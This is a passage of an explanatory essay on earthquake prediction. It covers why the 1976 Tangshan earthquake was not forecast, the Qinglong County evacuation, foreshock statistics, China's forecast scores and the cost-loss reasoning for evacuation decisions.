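A seismologist with all these readings in July 1976 could reasonably have worried about North China, but would have had little reason to pick out Tangshan. The stress readings pointed more to Beijing, and the gravity and magnetic anomalies were moving away from where the earthquake would start. Sornette and colleagues write that this pattern confused the Chinese seismologists and contributed to their failure.

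They make an exception for earth currents, which they believe could have shown where the earthquake would strike if anyone had known how to interpret them. This is doubtful. The amateurs' earth-current readings had not convinced the Canadian visitors of 1975. Zheng listed current anomalies at 13 stations, but a map in the State Seismological Bureau's own report on the disaster shows anomalies at 26 of 41 measuring sites. Some of those 26 were far from the epicentre, so officials could not have used the anomalies to decide which city to evacuate.

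Jin (1982), in *唐山地震前近震中区地电阻率的震前突变现象*, made a similar case for soil resistivity. A few of the 16 stations within 250 kilometres of the epicentre recorded sudden large changes in the last ten days before the earthquake, and these were concentrated near the fault that Jin held responsible. This evidence is more specific than most, but most of the stations recorded no such change, and Jin already knew which fault to look at.

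Unusually dry weather before the earthquake could explain some of the anomalies. Drought lowers the water level in wells and can raise the concentration of radon in the water. Sornette and colleagues say that this made them doubt for a while whether the wells, radon and resistivity had responded to the coming earthquake at all. They changed their minds when they mapped the readings and found that the anomalies lined up with geological structures. That is not very strong evidence, because groundwater also follows geological structures, so a drought might produce much the same map.

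The ground-level surveys had the same problem. *唐山地震前华北形变异常的回顾与启示*, a review of the archived survey records, found that groundwater had been falling since the late 1960s, mainly because farmers pumped more of it during the dry years. The land sank as a result, which seriously interfered with the search for movements caused by an earthquake. The review also suggests that drought may itself be a precursor of large earthquakes, so sinking ground should count as a sign as well as rising ground. But if both count, it is hard to think of a survey result that would have been reassuring.

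Hundreds of stations collected data, but there was no central database, and the Bureau relied on amateurs to draw conclusions from their own station's results. *The Trouble with Predicting Earthquakes* (Custer, 2010) translates a 2009 interview with Wang Chengmin, a forecaster at the Bureau. He recalled that officials received a big pile of "chaotic and contradictory" data, and said that two people using the same instruments and methods could get different results.

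### A pattern fitted after the event

Sornette and colleagues argue that simply counting all the anomalies together would have revealed what the separate readings did not. They fitted the dates to a formula that researchers had previously used for the failure of engineering structures and for financial crashes:

rate of anomalies ∝ (T − t)^(−α) × [1 + β cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)]

Here t is the present date and T is the critical time, when the formula's rate becomes infinite. T serves as the predicted date of the earthquake. The first factor makes anomalies more frequent as T approaches. With α at 0.7, one of the fitted values, the rate rises by about 60 percent each time the remaining time halves. The second factor adds bursts that come closer and closer together. With the fitted values of ω, the time remaining at each burst is a little over a quarter of the time remaining at the previous one.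 After a burst 100 days before the earthquake, for example, the next two would come about 28 and 8 days before it.

The formula fits the Tangshan list well. Sornette and colleagues fitted it to six stretches of the data, three of which ended three, five and ten days before the earthquake, and each fit put T within a day of the true date. They then made mock forecasts by refitting the formula on each of the last fifty days before the earthquake, using only the anomalies listed up to that day. The predicted date was highly uncertain until about a month before the earthquake. It became more precise from about twenty days before, though it tended to be five to ten days too early. In the last week, apart from a few unstable fits, the formula clearly indicated an imminent event.

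They also simulated an alarm that would sound when the predicted date was less than a week away and the range of likely dates was narrower than two weeks. In about 93 percent of simulated cases, it sounded within the last ten days before the earthquake, and in about 5 percent it sounded twenty to forty days early. The simulation assumed that anomalies follow the formula, so these percentages show that the rule can recover that pattern but are not evidence that other earthquakes produce it.

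An official would most want to know the false-alarm rate, but Sornette and colleagues say they could not estimate it because they had no records of anomalies from periods without an earthquake. They did show that anomalies occurring at random at a steady rate would almost never build up in this way, but that is an easy alternative to reject. Reports would also become more frequent if a drought worsened or, as at Haicheng, if the number of observers grew. In 1975, a single county in the region set up 500 observation posts.

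A list compiled after the event also makes almost any such formula look good. The compiler knows the date of the earthquake, searches the months just before it hardest, and tends to leave out readings that led nowhere. Sornette and colleagues compared Zheng's resistivity entries with published logs from six stations and found that the sixth, Mafang, was missing from Zheng's list because it had no anomaly. Another station, Changli, supplied four separate entries. A drifting line on a chart can therefore count as one anomaly or several, depending on how the compiler divides it, and a flat line isn't counted at all.

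The formula failed on Haicheng, the only other earthquake available to try it on. The Haicheng list has only 58 anomalies, in clusters with long gaps between them, and a statistical test rejected the fit. Sornette and colleagues point out that their count leaves out the foreshocks. That is a fair explanation, but the formula's only success is still on the data that suggested its value.

Sornette and colleagues compare the missing chart of anomalies with the 1986 Challenger disaster, when engineers could not convince their managers that cold weather made a launch dangerous. A clear chart of damage against temperature might have persuaded them. That chart works, as they stress, because it includes the flights that had no damage, but the Tangshan list has nothing equivalent to those flights.

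Mearns and Sornette, in *The Great 1976 Tangshan Earthquake*, go further and suggest that the same earthquake could be predicted today. Some Chinese seismologists are also optimistic. Zhang and Zhang (2016), in *地震预报可行性的科学与实践问题讨论*, hold that precursors are real but complex, and that prediction is possible once scientists have studied them enough. They may be right, but we can't tell from the Tangshan anomalies without a comparable record from years without a large earthquake.

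### The forecasts of July 1976

The claim that officials suppressed a warning concerns what people said in the weeks before the earthquake and does not depend on any formula. The fullest account here is by the journalist Qian Gang (2008), in *在地震預警問題的背後*, an essay on the politics of earthquake warnings.

Tangshan had been under a general alert for two years, because the State Council's document of June 1974 covered the whole region, but the Bureau was focused on Beijing. After two earthquakes of magnitude 6.3 in April 1976, one in Inner Mongolia and one in Hebei, forecasters disagreed about what to expect next. In May and June, anomalies east of Beijing became more obvious, and the capital's own seismological team urgently alerted the Bureau. Qian quotes the team's judgement that the background trend towards an earthquake of magnitude 5 or above was strengthening from the second half of the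 year, which gave officials little to act on.

Meanwhile, Sichuan province in the south-west had issued its own short-term forecast. Crowds in Chengdu ran into the street in heavy rain after a siren went off by mistake, and the authorities evacuated all 50,000 people from the town of Guanxian. June ended without an earthquake. The Bureau had sent observers from Beijing and Hebei to Sichuan, which weakened monitoring around the capital. The disorder in Sichuan also made people more nervous about raising an alarm in Beijing.

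People who believe in a cover-up rely mainly on the written forecast of 14 July, which predicted an earthquake of magnitude 5 or above between 15 July and 5 August. The Taipei Times attributes it to a forecaster named Huang, though popular accounts sometimes connect it with Wang Chengmin or Geng Qingguo. The newspaper's source was Zhang Qingzhou, who had lost two relatives in the earthquake and interviewed many surviving experts for a book. Zhang called the forecast "very accurate" and credited a local seismologist, Tian Jinwu, with another accurate one.

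The Bureau's conference in Tangshan began on 14 July, and on the evening of the 16th Wang gave his warning in an informal talk to about sixty of the participants. Accounts of what he said differ. According to the United Nations' *Integration of Public Administration and Earthquake Science* (1996), an exhibit about Qinglong County, a listener's notes recorded a strong possibility of a magnitude 5 earthquake "in the Tangshan region" between 22 July and 5 August, and a likely magnitude 8 later in the year. Qian, who does not name the speakers, reports the same dates and a magnitude of about 5, but gives a wider area covering Beijing, Tianjin and Tangshan and does not mention a magnitude 8. The exhibit's version is much more impressive, but it is not independent of Wang, who helped to design the exhibit.

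Geng's part is less clear. He worked in the Beijing team and is best known for arguing that severe droughts come before large earthquakes. A drought covers a whole region for many months, so forecasters could not have used this theory alone to predict which city an earthquake would hit, or in which week. Qian credits the Beijing alert to the team as a whole. He had edited a book on Chinese disasters with Geng, so his account may be sympathetic to the forecasters.

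On 26 July the Bureau's analysts met the Beijing team and failed to agree. Qian reports that somebody at the meeting cited the unrest in Sichuan as a reason for caution. The next day, the Bureau's leaders heard from their forecasters and decided to take a week to prepare, mark out a danger zone and send teams to "catch the earthquake". The earthquake struck less than a day later. In another account, Cha Zhiyuan, a deputy head of the Bureau, told Wang on 27 July that the leaders were very busy and would discuss the matter the following week. Cha disputes this and says Wang had told them there would be no major earthquake.

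The official explanation changed. After Mao's death the authorities blamed the Gang of Four, the radical faction around Mao's wife, for sabotaging the work. By the early reform period, according to Qian, they said the fundamental reason was poor knowledge of how earthquakes happen. The seismological authorities had reasons to prefer either explanation to one about their own decisions. The Taipei Times reports that they complained when the first public account, in 1979, left out a phrase about "factional interference". When national radio broadcast Qian's book on the earthquake, it cut the chapter about the Bureau at the Bureau's request. The Bureau's director, Liu Yingyong, seems to have been harder on himself in private. Wang recalled him saying after the disaster that he owed "a blood debt to the people".

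This evidence shows that officials later discouraged discussion and that fear of panic influenced at least one meeting, but not that officials held back a forecast of the disaster. Qian writes that the Bureau did not send the government a formal forecast based on any of the alerts, and the accounts of the July meetings describe disagreement and delay. Carmichael writes that the experts who met in Tangshan in mid-July saw no sign of activity above magnitude 5, their threshold for reporting to the civil authorities.

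The forecast magnitudes were also far too low. An earthquake of magnitude 5 would have cracked some walls, and one of magnitude 7.8 releases about 16,000 times as much energy. "Magnitude 5 or above" technically included the Tangshan earthquake but gave no indication that it would be so large. The forecast dates were more impressive. Li and Sornette's catalogue contains 139 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5 around Bohai Bay since the early 1900s, a little over one a year, so a random fifteen-day window would contain one at most about 5 percent of the time. A single forecast that succeeds at those odds deserves attention, but several people were making forecasts that summer, and nobody has published a full list of them. Wang made the same point about the 2008 earthquake when he told his interviewer that many who boasted of predicting it did not mention the times they had predicted an earthquake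 and nothing happened.

The Taipei Times wrote that international experts considered the earthquake "highly predictable", but the expert it quoted, the Australian seismologist Gary Gibson, was more careful. He said there was enough data "retrospectively" and that precursors were "recorded but not recognized".

### Qinglong County

One listener at Wang's talk, Wang Chunqing, did act on it. He was 21 and ran the earthquake programme of Qinglong, a largely agricultural county of more than 470,000 people. The county had set up the programme in response to the 1974 document. It had since distributed 70,000 books on earthquakes, and the 500 observation posts of 1975 also belonged to the county.

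According to the United Nations exhibit, Wang Chunqing came home on 21 July and reported the talk to the county's leaders, along with recent readings from the county's own stations. On 24 July the county's party committee issued a warning by telephone and loudspeaker, and at an already planned farming conference. By 26 July more than 60 percent of the people had moved out of their homes. The county secretary, Ran Guangqi, had moved into a tent to set an example. Everyone else had instructions to keep doors and windows open, and schools held their lessons outside.

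The local evidence was mixed. At one high school, a team of pupils used instruments to monitor magnetism, stress and well levels, and saw nothing unusual. Another team watched animals, and saw weasels and rats moving about in daylight. The teacher gave more weight to the animals' behaviour and organised a round-the-clock watch. If the earthquake had not come, the instrument readings would have looked like the better evidence.

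According to the exhibit, the earthquake destroyed more than 180,000 buildings in Qinglong, over 7,000 of which collapsed completely, but only one person there died, of a heart attack, compared with 240,000 in Tangshan and the other surrounding counties. Qian also reports one death and says 7,300 buildings collapsed, but the Chinese word he uses usually counts rooms. The 180,000 figure probably counts rooms too, since that many buildings would mean one for every two or three inhabitants.

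Comparing Qinglong with Tangshan is misleading because the county was 115 kilometres away. Moderate damage extended about 75 kilometres north and south of Tangshan and 120 kilometres east and west, so Qinglong was near or beyond the edge of that zone. Beijing was only somewhat farther from the epicentre and received no warning, and it had at least 50 deaths in a far larger population. It would be better to compare Qinglong with unprepared counties that were at a similar distance and had similar houses, but the exhibit does not include that comparison.

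The exhibit's figures also suggest that the shaking in Qinglong was survivable. If 60 percent of the people were outside, up to 190,000 were still sleeping in their houses, and none of them died under a falling roof. The people who stayed may have had sturdier houses, and the open doors may have helped some get out. Even so, if so many people survived indoors, the evacuation probably saved dozens or perhaps hundreds of lives in the county, rather than the many thousands that the contrast with Tangshan implies.

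The basic story is still fairly well supported. Qian traces the figures to a bulletin that the State Seismological Bureau issued on 8 November 1976, just over three months after the earthquake. The Bureau had little reason to invent a story in which a county prepared because of a talk by one of the Bureau's staff, since that made the Bureau's own inaction look worse. United Nations officials later visited and read the county's files from 1976. The magnitude 8 forecast and the number of lives saved, which make the story famous, are doubtful. Some retellings even have all 470,000 residents leaving their homes.

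Qinglong's leaders acted on a forecast of magnitude 5 for an area that probably included Beijing and Tianjin. They would have looked foolish if nothing had happened. Their measures caused relatively little disruption, since it was July and most residents were farmers who could live in tents for a while.

### What it would have taken to empty Tangshan

Tangshan had just over a million people, and the area of severe destruction was about 36 kilometres long and 15 wide. To evacuate only that area, officials would have needed to know the location to within a few tens of kilometres. The forecasters were discussing an area that stretched roughly 200 kilometres from Tangshan to Beijing. The anomaly count that Sornette and colleagues propose would not have narrowed this down, because it gives only a date. An evacuation order based on it would have had to cover Beijing and Tianjin as well.

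Officials would also have needed a time limit. Warm weather made sleeping outdoors easier than at Haicheng, but stopping work in a city of mines and factories for the three weeks that Huang's forecast covered would have been very expensive. They would also have needed a reason to expect a very large earthquake, because a magnitude 5 would not justify evacuating a city of that size. The forecast magnitude was too low at Haicheng too, but the foreshocks there pointed to a location and made the threat seem urgent, while the forecasters at Tangshan had only a rough idea of the dates.

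A milder warning would have required much less. Qian asks whether the seismologists could have told the government of their doubts earlier, and whether the government could have started by "passing the word", as Qinglong did. He is unsure that this would work in a large city, where a hint from the authorities might cause the kind of panic seen in Chengdu. Qinglong's easiest measure, leaving the doors open, would have achieved little in central Tangshan, where people hardly had time to reach them. Sleeping outside would have helped a great deal. If a public notice had persuaded one resident in ten to do so, and they would otherwise have faced the average risk of dying, about 13,000 fewer people would have died.

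The same notice would have gone to Beijing and Tianjin, where most people would have spent uncomfortable nights outside for little benefit. The Bureau's leaders had wanted a week to mark out the danger zone, but they probably could not have done so with another week of the same readings.

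## How often are such signals followed by a large earthquake?

Haicheng counts as one hit and Tangshan as one miss, and two cases are very weak evidence about how often warnings succeed. Someone who starts by treating every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a uniform prior) would be 95 percent sure that the rate lay between 2.5 and 97.5 percent. After one hit and one miss, the probability density of a hit rate p is 6p(1 − p), and the 95 percent range narrows only to about 9 to 91 percent.

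Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the two earthquakes as a random sample. People remember them because one warning went unusually well and the other earthquake was unusually deadly. The two cases also don't show how often alarms are false. We know of the false alarms in Liaoning in January 1975 and in Sichuan in June 1976 partly because large earthquakes struck the same provinces soon afterwards. A false alarm in a quiet year would have been less well recorded.

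To do better, we need to know how often a given signal precedes large earthquakes and how often it appears without one following. Nobody has the second figure for the changes in wells, radon and earth currents at Tangshan, but seismologists have long records of both for foreshocks.

### How many large earthquakes have foreshocks

The share of large earthquakes preceded by recognisable foreshocks depends heavily on the method used to identify them. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported in 2023 on a worldwide study of earthquakes above magnitude 7. Thorne Lay and his colleagues ran three algorithms on the same catalogue and found recognisable foreshocks before anywhere from 15 to 43 percent of the earthquakes.

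Estimates for California are mostly higher. *Analysis of Foreshock Sequences in California and Implications for Earthquake Triggering* (Shearer and Chen, 2015) found that 53 percent of isolated earthquakes of about magnitude 5 had at least one foreshock within 30 days and 5 kilometres. *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California* (Trugman and Ross) used a much more detailed catalogue and found raised activity before 72 percent of earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above.

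Better instruments seem to explain only part of the higher figure. According to Eos' *Are we really seeing more foreshocks with enhanced catalogs*, published estimates for southern California run from 19 to 72 percent. Khan and colleagues found that simply counting small earthquakes near large ones gives a high rate with either an ordinary or a detailed catalogue. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does foreshock identification depend on seismic monitoring capability?*, found that better monitoring makes little difference with some methods. The largest foreshock is often not much smaller than the main earthquake, so even a fairly crude network will record it.

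The number of foreshocks found also depends on how earthquakes are sorted. A standard algorithm links each earthquake to the earlier one most likely to have set it off, and assumes that bigger earthquakes influence a wider area for longer. This suits aftershocks, but it can fail to connect a tiny foreshock with the large earthquake that follows. Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, in effect ran the algorithm backwards in time, so that the later earthquake had the wider reach. They found more foreshocks in southern California, particularly small ones. They don't claim the new count is correct, because nobody knows which real earthquakes set off which others.

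A higher share does not necessarily help a forecaster. A definition of foreshocks loose enough to cover activity before 72 percent of earthquakes will also cover activity in many weeks when no larger earthquake follows.

### How many small earthquakes lead to larger ones

The classic figures come from *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (Jones, 1985). Jones, who had also helped to map the Haicheng foreshocks, found that 6 percent of earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above were followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres. This percentage hardly changed for starting magnitudes between 3 and 5.

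Most of those larger earthquakes were still small. After a shock of magnitude 3 or above, the chance of one of magnitude 5 or more was below 1 percent. It rose to about 6.5 percent when the first shock was at least magnitude 5. A USGS answer preserved in the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ* gives the 6 percent as the chance of a "large earthquake nearby", where Jones had written "larger", and so greatly overstates the chance that a small shock will be followed by a large one.

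Jones's figures give a rough estimate for Haicheng if we assume that the larger earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, as is usual. A shock of magnitude 4.7, the size of the largest Haicheng foreshock, would then have about a 0.015 percent chance, or one in 6,600, of leading to one of magnitude 7.3. The true chance was presumably higher, since officials had hundreds of shocks to go on rather than one and the figures come from California rather than Liaoning, but it's hard to believe it was close to 50 percent.

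The danger also fades quickly. Jones found that the larger earthquake was most likely in the first hour, and that the chance then fell roughly in inverse proportion to elapsed time. By that rule, a day without a larger earthquake leaves only about a third of the risk that remained after the first hour. The Haicheng earthquake came almost twelve hours after its largest foreshock.

Japan now bases a public notice on statistics of this kind. On 8 December 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 struck off Aomori, in northern Honshu, and the weather agency issued an advisory that a much larger one might follow. Adnkronos' *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake* (2025) reports that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more along that coast is about 0.1 percent in normal times and about 1 percent in the week after one of magnitude 7 or more. The advisory did not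 ask anyone to evacuate in advance. The agency lifted it after a week, and the larger earthquake had not occurred (Malay Mail, 2025).

If the 1 percent is right, about 99 of every 100 such advisories will be false alarms, and the agency knows this when it issues them. Whether an advisory counts as a false alarm also depends on how long it lasts. In July 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 struck off Kamchatka in the Russian Far East, and one of magnitude 8.8 followed ten days later. A seven-day advisory issued after the first earthquake would have expired before the second and been counted as a false alarm.

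### From a strong signal to a small probability

Jones found that a magnitude 3 shock raises the danger nearby by several orders of magnitude, yet the danger stays small. An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a district has a large earthquake in one week in 100,000, or about once in 1,900 years. Suppose also that a swarm of small shocks precedes half of these earthquakes, and that a similar swarm occurs in one ordinary week in 1,000.

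The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.001, which is 500. This is an excellent signal by most standards, since the barking dog of the earlier example had a ratio of three. To get the probability, multiply the starting odds by the ratio:

1/100,000 × 500 = 0.005, or about 0.5 percent

The same sum is easier to follow with whole numbers. Imagine watching 1,000 such districts for 192 years, which gives about 10 million weeks.

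| | Large earthquake that week | No large earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| **Swarm** | 50 | 10,000 |
| **No swarm** | 50 | 9,989,900 |

Of the 10,050 weeks with a swarm, 50 have a large earthquake. A swarm makes a large earthquake 500 times more likely, but there is still a 99.5 percent chance that none will occur. Whether a 0.5 percent chance is enough to act on depends on how much expense and disruption the action would cause.

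If every large earthquake had a swarm before it, instead of half of them, the probability that a large earthquake follows a swarm would only double, to about 1 percent. If harmless swarms were ten times rarer, it would rise to nearly 5 percent. Telling harmless swarms from dangerous ones could therefore improve warnings much more than finding more foreshocks before past earthquakes, which much of the research has tried to do.

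### Can anyone recognise a foreshock in time?

Seismologists disagree about whether foreshocks differ recognisably from other earthquakes. On one view, any earthquake can trigger others, occasionally including a larger one, and a foreshock is just an ordinary earthquake that did so. On the other view, some process that prepares the fault to break, such as slow slipping or moving fluids, produces foreshocks and might leave traces in them. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, think that ordinary triggering explains most observations, and call the general use of foreshocks for prediction "statistically fragile".

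One recent result is more encouraging. After a large earthquake, aftershocks normally keep the ground shaking at a steady, raised level. Lippiello, Godano and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Recognizing the Waveform of Foreshocks*, noticed that after several large foreshocks the signal instead rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. They built an index of this pattern from the first 45 minutes of recording and applied it to 68 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more. It flagged 10 of the 11 that turned out to be foreshocks, and 4 of the other 57.

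These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 13, which would raise the chance that a flagged earthquake is followed by a larger one from Jones's 6 percent to roughly 45 percent. That would be a remarkable warning, but the figures come from only eleven foreshocks, and some of those were probably the same earthquakes in which the team first saw the pattern. *Cracking the Code of Foreshocks* (2025), the lead author's account for the Earth Observatory of Singapore, names Tohoku, Iquique and Ridgecrest as examples. The index would also not have helped at Haicheng, where the largest foreshock was below magnitude 5. And 45 minutes is a long wait if the larger earthquake is most likely to come within the hour.

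Another method uses the b-value, which measures the proportion of small earthquakes to large ones. The b-value tends to rise during ordinary aftershocks. If it falls after a strong earthquake, a "traffic light" system turns red to warn that a larger one may be coming. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) reviews a trial on the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California. The b-value fell by about 23 percent after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake, giving a red light. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake followed, after which the b-value rose by about 26 percent, giving a green light. Both lights were correct, but researchers calculated them afterwards, feeding in the data as if it were arriving live. Zhuang and Sornette warn that b-values are very sensitive to missing small earthquakes, and networks miss many of them just after a large earthquake.

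*Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization of earthquake catalog* (Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues, 2026) applies machine learning to the small earthquakes recorded in the years before five large ones. It groups the small earthquakes into linked "families", describes each family by about 100 measurements, and uses an algorithm to sort the families into types. Before three of the large earthquakes, in Türkiye, Italy and Chile, a distinctive type of tightly packed, fast-growing family appeared between two weeks and eight months ahead. There was no such warning before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake in Italy or the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan. At Noto, the most alarming families came just after a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, and the activity then changed to a calmer type before the magnitude 7.5 main shock.

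The team picked three of the five earthquakes because earlier studies had already found a build-up before them, so three out of five isn't a hit rate. They also stepped forward through the data as a forecaster would, but on the same five earthquakes. Small families of the most alarming type had appeared years earlier in both Türkiye and Italy, and no large earthquake followed soon after. A forecaster would need to know how often that happens in regions that stay quiet, which can't be worked out from five catalogues that all end in a disaster. In GFZ's own summary, *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered*, Karimpouli says that the method can't predict earthquakes deterministically but can show when a fault is behaving unusually.

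Triantafyllou, Zavyalov and colleagues (2026) have already studied the Kamchatka earthquake in a similar way, in *Virtual Real-Time (VRT) forecasting of the Kamchatka 29 July 2025 mega earthquake*. They reported highly significant changes in the seismicity before it and argued that foreshocks can be recognised beforehand. However, they worked in "virtual" real time, so they already knew which earthquake to look at.

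*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* explains that findings about precursors rest heavily on past earthquakes and need to be tested on future ones before anyone can rely on them. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group, has a well-established way to do this. Forecasters agree on the rules and submit their models, and the group then scores the models on earthquakes that happen afterward. According to Zhuang and Sornette, the models that do best in these tests nearly always combine a version of ordinary triggering with a map of where earthquakes usually happen.

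### How China's official forecasts scored

China has produced something close to such a test for decades. Its seismologists meet every year and mark on a map the areas where they expect strong earthquakes in the next twelve months. Since they do this in advance and for most of the country, one can count the false alarms and misses as well as the hits. Shi, Liu and Zhang (2001) did so in *An evaluation of Chinese annual earthquake predictions, 1990–1998*, using a measure called the R score:

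R = (earthquakes inside the marked areas ÷ all earthquakes) − (marked area without an earthquake ÷ all area without an earthquake)

A perfect set of forecasts scores 1, and a score of 0 means the forecasts have no skill. Marking the whole country catches every earthquake but puts every quiet area under a false alarm, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Marking nothing gives 0 − 0 = 0. Marking a random tenth of the country catches about a tenth of the earthquakes and raises false alarms over about a tenth of the quiet area, so the score is again about 0.

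The Chinese forecasts scored an average of 0.184 over the nine years. A forecaster can score above zero just by marking the places where earthquakes are common. Shi and his co-authors calculated that random guesses weighted towards the more active regions would average 0.123. That is about two-thirds of the official score, and such guesses use neither anomalies nor an annual meeting. They concluded that prediction in China was barely better than chance.

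This sobering result comes from people inside the field, and it concerns annual forecasts for large areas. Those are easier to get right than the predictions needed for an evacuation order, which must specify a place and a period of a few days.

*Statistic and review of China’s earthquake prediction score* (2009), from the Chinese earthquake administration's Institute of Geology, counts 77 medium-term, short-term or imminent predictions in forty years. Published the year after a catastrophic earthquake in Sichuan, it argues that one failure does not cancel this record. That is reasonable, because one miss proves no more than one hit. But the paper's summary gives no number of false alarms or misses, so nobody could calculate an R score from it.

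Luck alone could produce 77 successful forecasts if enough were made. A random fifteen-day forecast for the region around Tangshan had up to a 5 percent chance of coming true. At 5 percent, 77 successes would take about 1,540 forecasts, or 38 a year, which is not many for a country with earthquake offices in nearly every province. The 77 may still reflect skill, but they are little evidence of it unless we know how many forecasts were made in total.

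### Is Haicheng the only success?

Popular accounts often call Haicheng the only successful prediction of a major earthquake. Chinese seismologists disagree, and usually mention Songpan and Menglian.

The Songpan earthquakes followed the Sichuan alarm that had made Beijing's forecasters so cautious. In August 1976, less than a month after Tangshan, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and a slightly smaller one struck the mountains of northern Sichuan. The province had been forecasting a large earthquake since June and had renewed its warnings, so the August warning can reasonably be counted as a success. The June warning should then be counted as a failure, because the authorities emptied Guanxian, more than 150 kilometres to the south, two months too early. Only about 40 people died in the earthquakes, but this is weak evidence that the warnings worked, since few people lived near the epicentres.

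Menglian County, in Yunnan on the border with Myanmar, had a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in July 1995 and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake two days later. Officials had warned of a larger shock, and about a dozen people died. As at Haicheng, strong foreshocks had given people a reason to stay out of their houses even without official advice, so it's difficult to say how much the warning helped.

It is hard to find a standard that only Haicheng meets. Haicheng and the other cases all fail as predictions in the strict sense. If a usable warning is enough, Songpan and Menglian probably qualify too. These additional cases don't give a hit rate, because people found them by looking for successes.

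### Parkfield and Kumamoto

The fairest test of a single earthquake prediction took place at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there six times between 1857 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985 American scientists forecast with 95 percent confidence that the next would come before 1993, and they installed instruments throughout the area to record any warning signs.

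In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 shock at Parkfield set off a public alert, with an estimated 37 percent chance of the expected earthquake within three days, but no such earthquake followed. Seismologists later lowered their estimates, putting the chance at only 18 percent even after a magnitude 5 shock at the right spot. The earthquake finally came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the deadline, with no foreshocks and no clear warning on the instruments. Tangshan's forecasters had poor data and no central database, which might explain their failure, but Parkfield had some of the best equipment in the world on the right stretch of fault.

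The scientists did get the place and the approximate size right. A map of b-values published seven years before the earthquake had also marked a highly stressed patch of the fault. Nanjo, Rundle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* that the areas of low b-value on the map contained 99 percent of the slip. But the break started at the opposite end from the one in 1966, which surprised the scientists who made the map.

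After the 2016 earthquakes at Kumamoto in southern Japan, Nanjo and his colleagues found that b-values had risen along the broken faults but fallen in one unbroken section, an area of roughly 19 by 11 kilometres. In 2019 they named that section, in print and at a press conference, as the most likely place for the next earthquake to begin. On 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake started 2.9 kilometres outside the edge of the area on the map, but inside the zone of low b-values at depth.

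This is an impressive success, and the announcement beforehand makes it much better evidence than a pattern found afterwards. Nanjo and his colleagues add that one earthquake cannot show how well a method works, and they have already named the next place to watch. However, the method gave no date, so a town that evacuated in 2019 would have waited seven years for the earthquake.

### After Wenchuan, stronger buildings

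On 12 May 2008 an earthquake of about magnitude 8 struck Wenchuan in Sichuan. It had no foreshocks, and officials gave no warning. About 87,000 people died or went missing, including more than 5,000 schoolchildren, many of them in badly built classrooms.

The government's main response was to make buildings safer. In December 2008 it revised the national earthquake law to require new schools and hospitals to be stronger than ordinary buildings in the same area, and in 2009 it began a three-year programme to reinforce or rebuild unsafe schools nationwide. It has since built a national early-warning network. China still tries to predict earthquakes as well, since the law provides for official forecasts and the annual meetings continue.

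In 1974 China in effect told its American visitors that it had to predict earthquakes because it could not afford to rebuild its villages. By 2008 it was far richer, and stronger buildings were a more realistic option. Reinforcing schools costs money even in the many places that will not have an earthquake for centuries. But a reinforced school protects its pupils whether or not there are foreshocks, and nobody has to decide whether a few hundred small tremors will be followed by a large earthquake.

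## How likely must a disaster be before costly action is justified?

Leaving home after a swarm of small earthquakes costs the same whether or not a large one follows, but it only helps if one does. The cost-loss rule, a standard tool in weather forecasting, gives the probability of a large earthquake at which the expected benefit of leaving equals the cost.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a large earthquake strikes while people are away, and C the cost of leaving. Let A be the avoidable loss (the harm that leaving would prevent), and U the harm that would happen anyway, such as the collapse of the house.

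| | Large earthquake | No large earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave** | C + U | C |
| **Stay** | A + U | 0 |

The expected cost is C + pU for leaving and pA + pU for staying. The term pU is on both sides and cancels, so leaving is better on average when

pA > C, or p > C/A

The action threshold is therefore C/A. Damage to buildings doesn't affect it, however large, because an evacuation doesn't save buildings. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, use the same rule in a different form, counting an action as worthwhile when pL/C is above 1, where L is the avoidable loss. Marzocchi and Woo (2009) had proposed a similar approach for deciding when to evacuate the area around Vesuvius.

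To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that leaving home for three days costs $300 per person in lost work, transport and shelter. A person who stays has a 1 percent chance of dying if the earthquake comes, and leaving removes 80 percent of that risk. The government values preventing one death at $5 million.

A = 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000,000 = $40,000

C/A = $300 ÷ $40,000 = 0.75 percent

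At exactly this threshold, about one evacuation in 133 is followed by an earthquake, so the government should tolerate up to about 132 false alarms for each correct one. The swarm in the previous section's example would not justify evacuation, because its 0.5 percent chance is below the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on the buildings. In Tangshan city, about one resident in eight died. If officials had known that risk beforehand, the avoidable loss would have been $500,000 per person and the threshold 0.06 percent. The season also matters because camping in winter can kill people. One death per 100,000 evacuees would add $50 to the cost per person and raise the threshold to about 0.9 percent.

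The probability must also cover the same period as the cost. If the danger falls in inverse proportion to the time since the shock, as Jones found in California, about five-sixths of the first week's risk (counting from the end of the first hour) comes in the first three days. Staying away for the other four days would cost another $400 per person and avoid only the remaining sixth. An evacuation that was justified at first may therefore not be worth continuing, even without evidence that the danger has passed.

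*Earthquake forecasting* (2013) applies the same reasoning to a policy of issuing alarms over many years. The average loss per year is

r = αλν + βτ + γλ(1 − ν)

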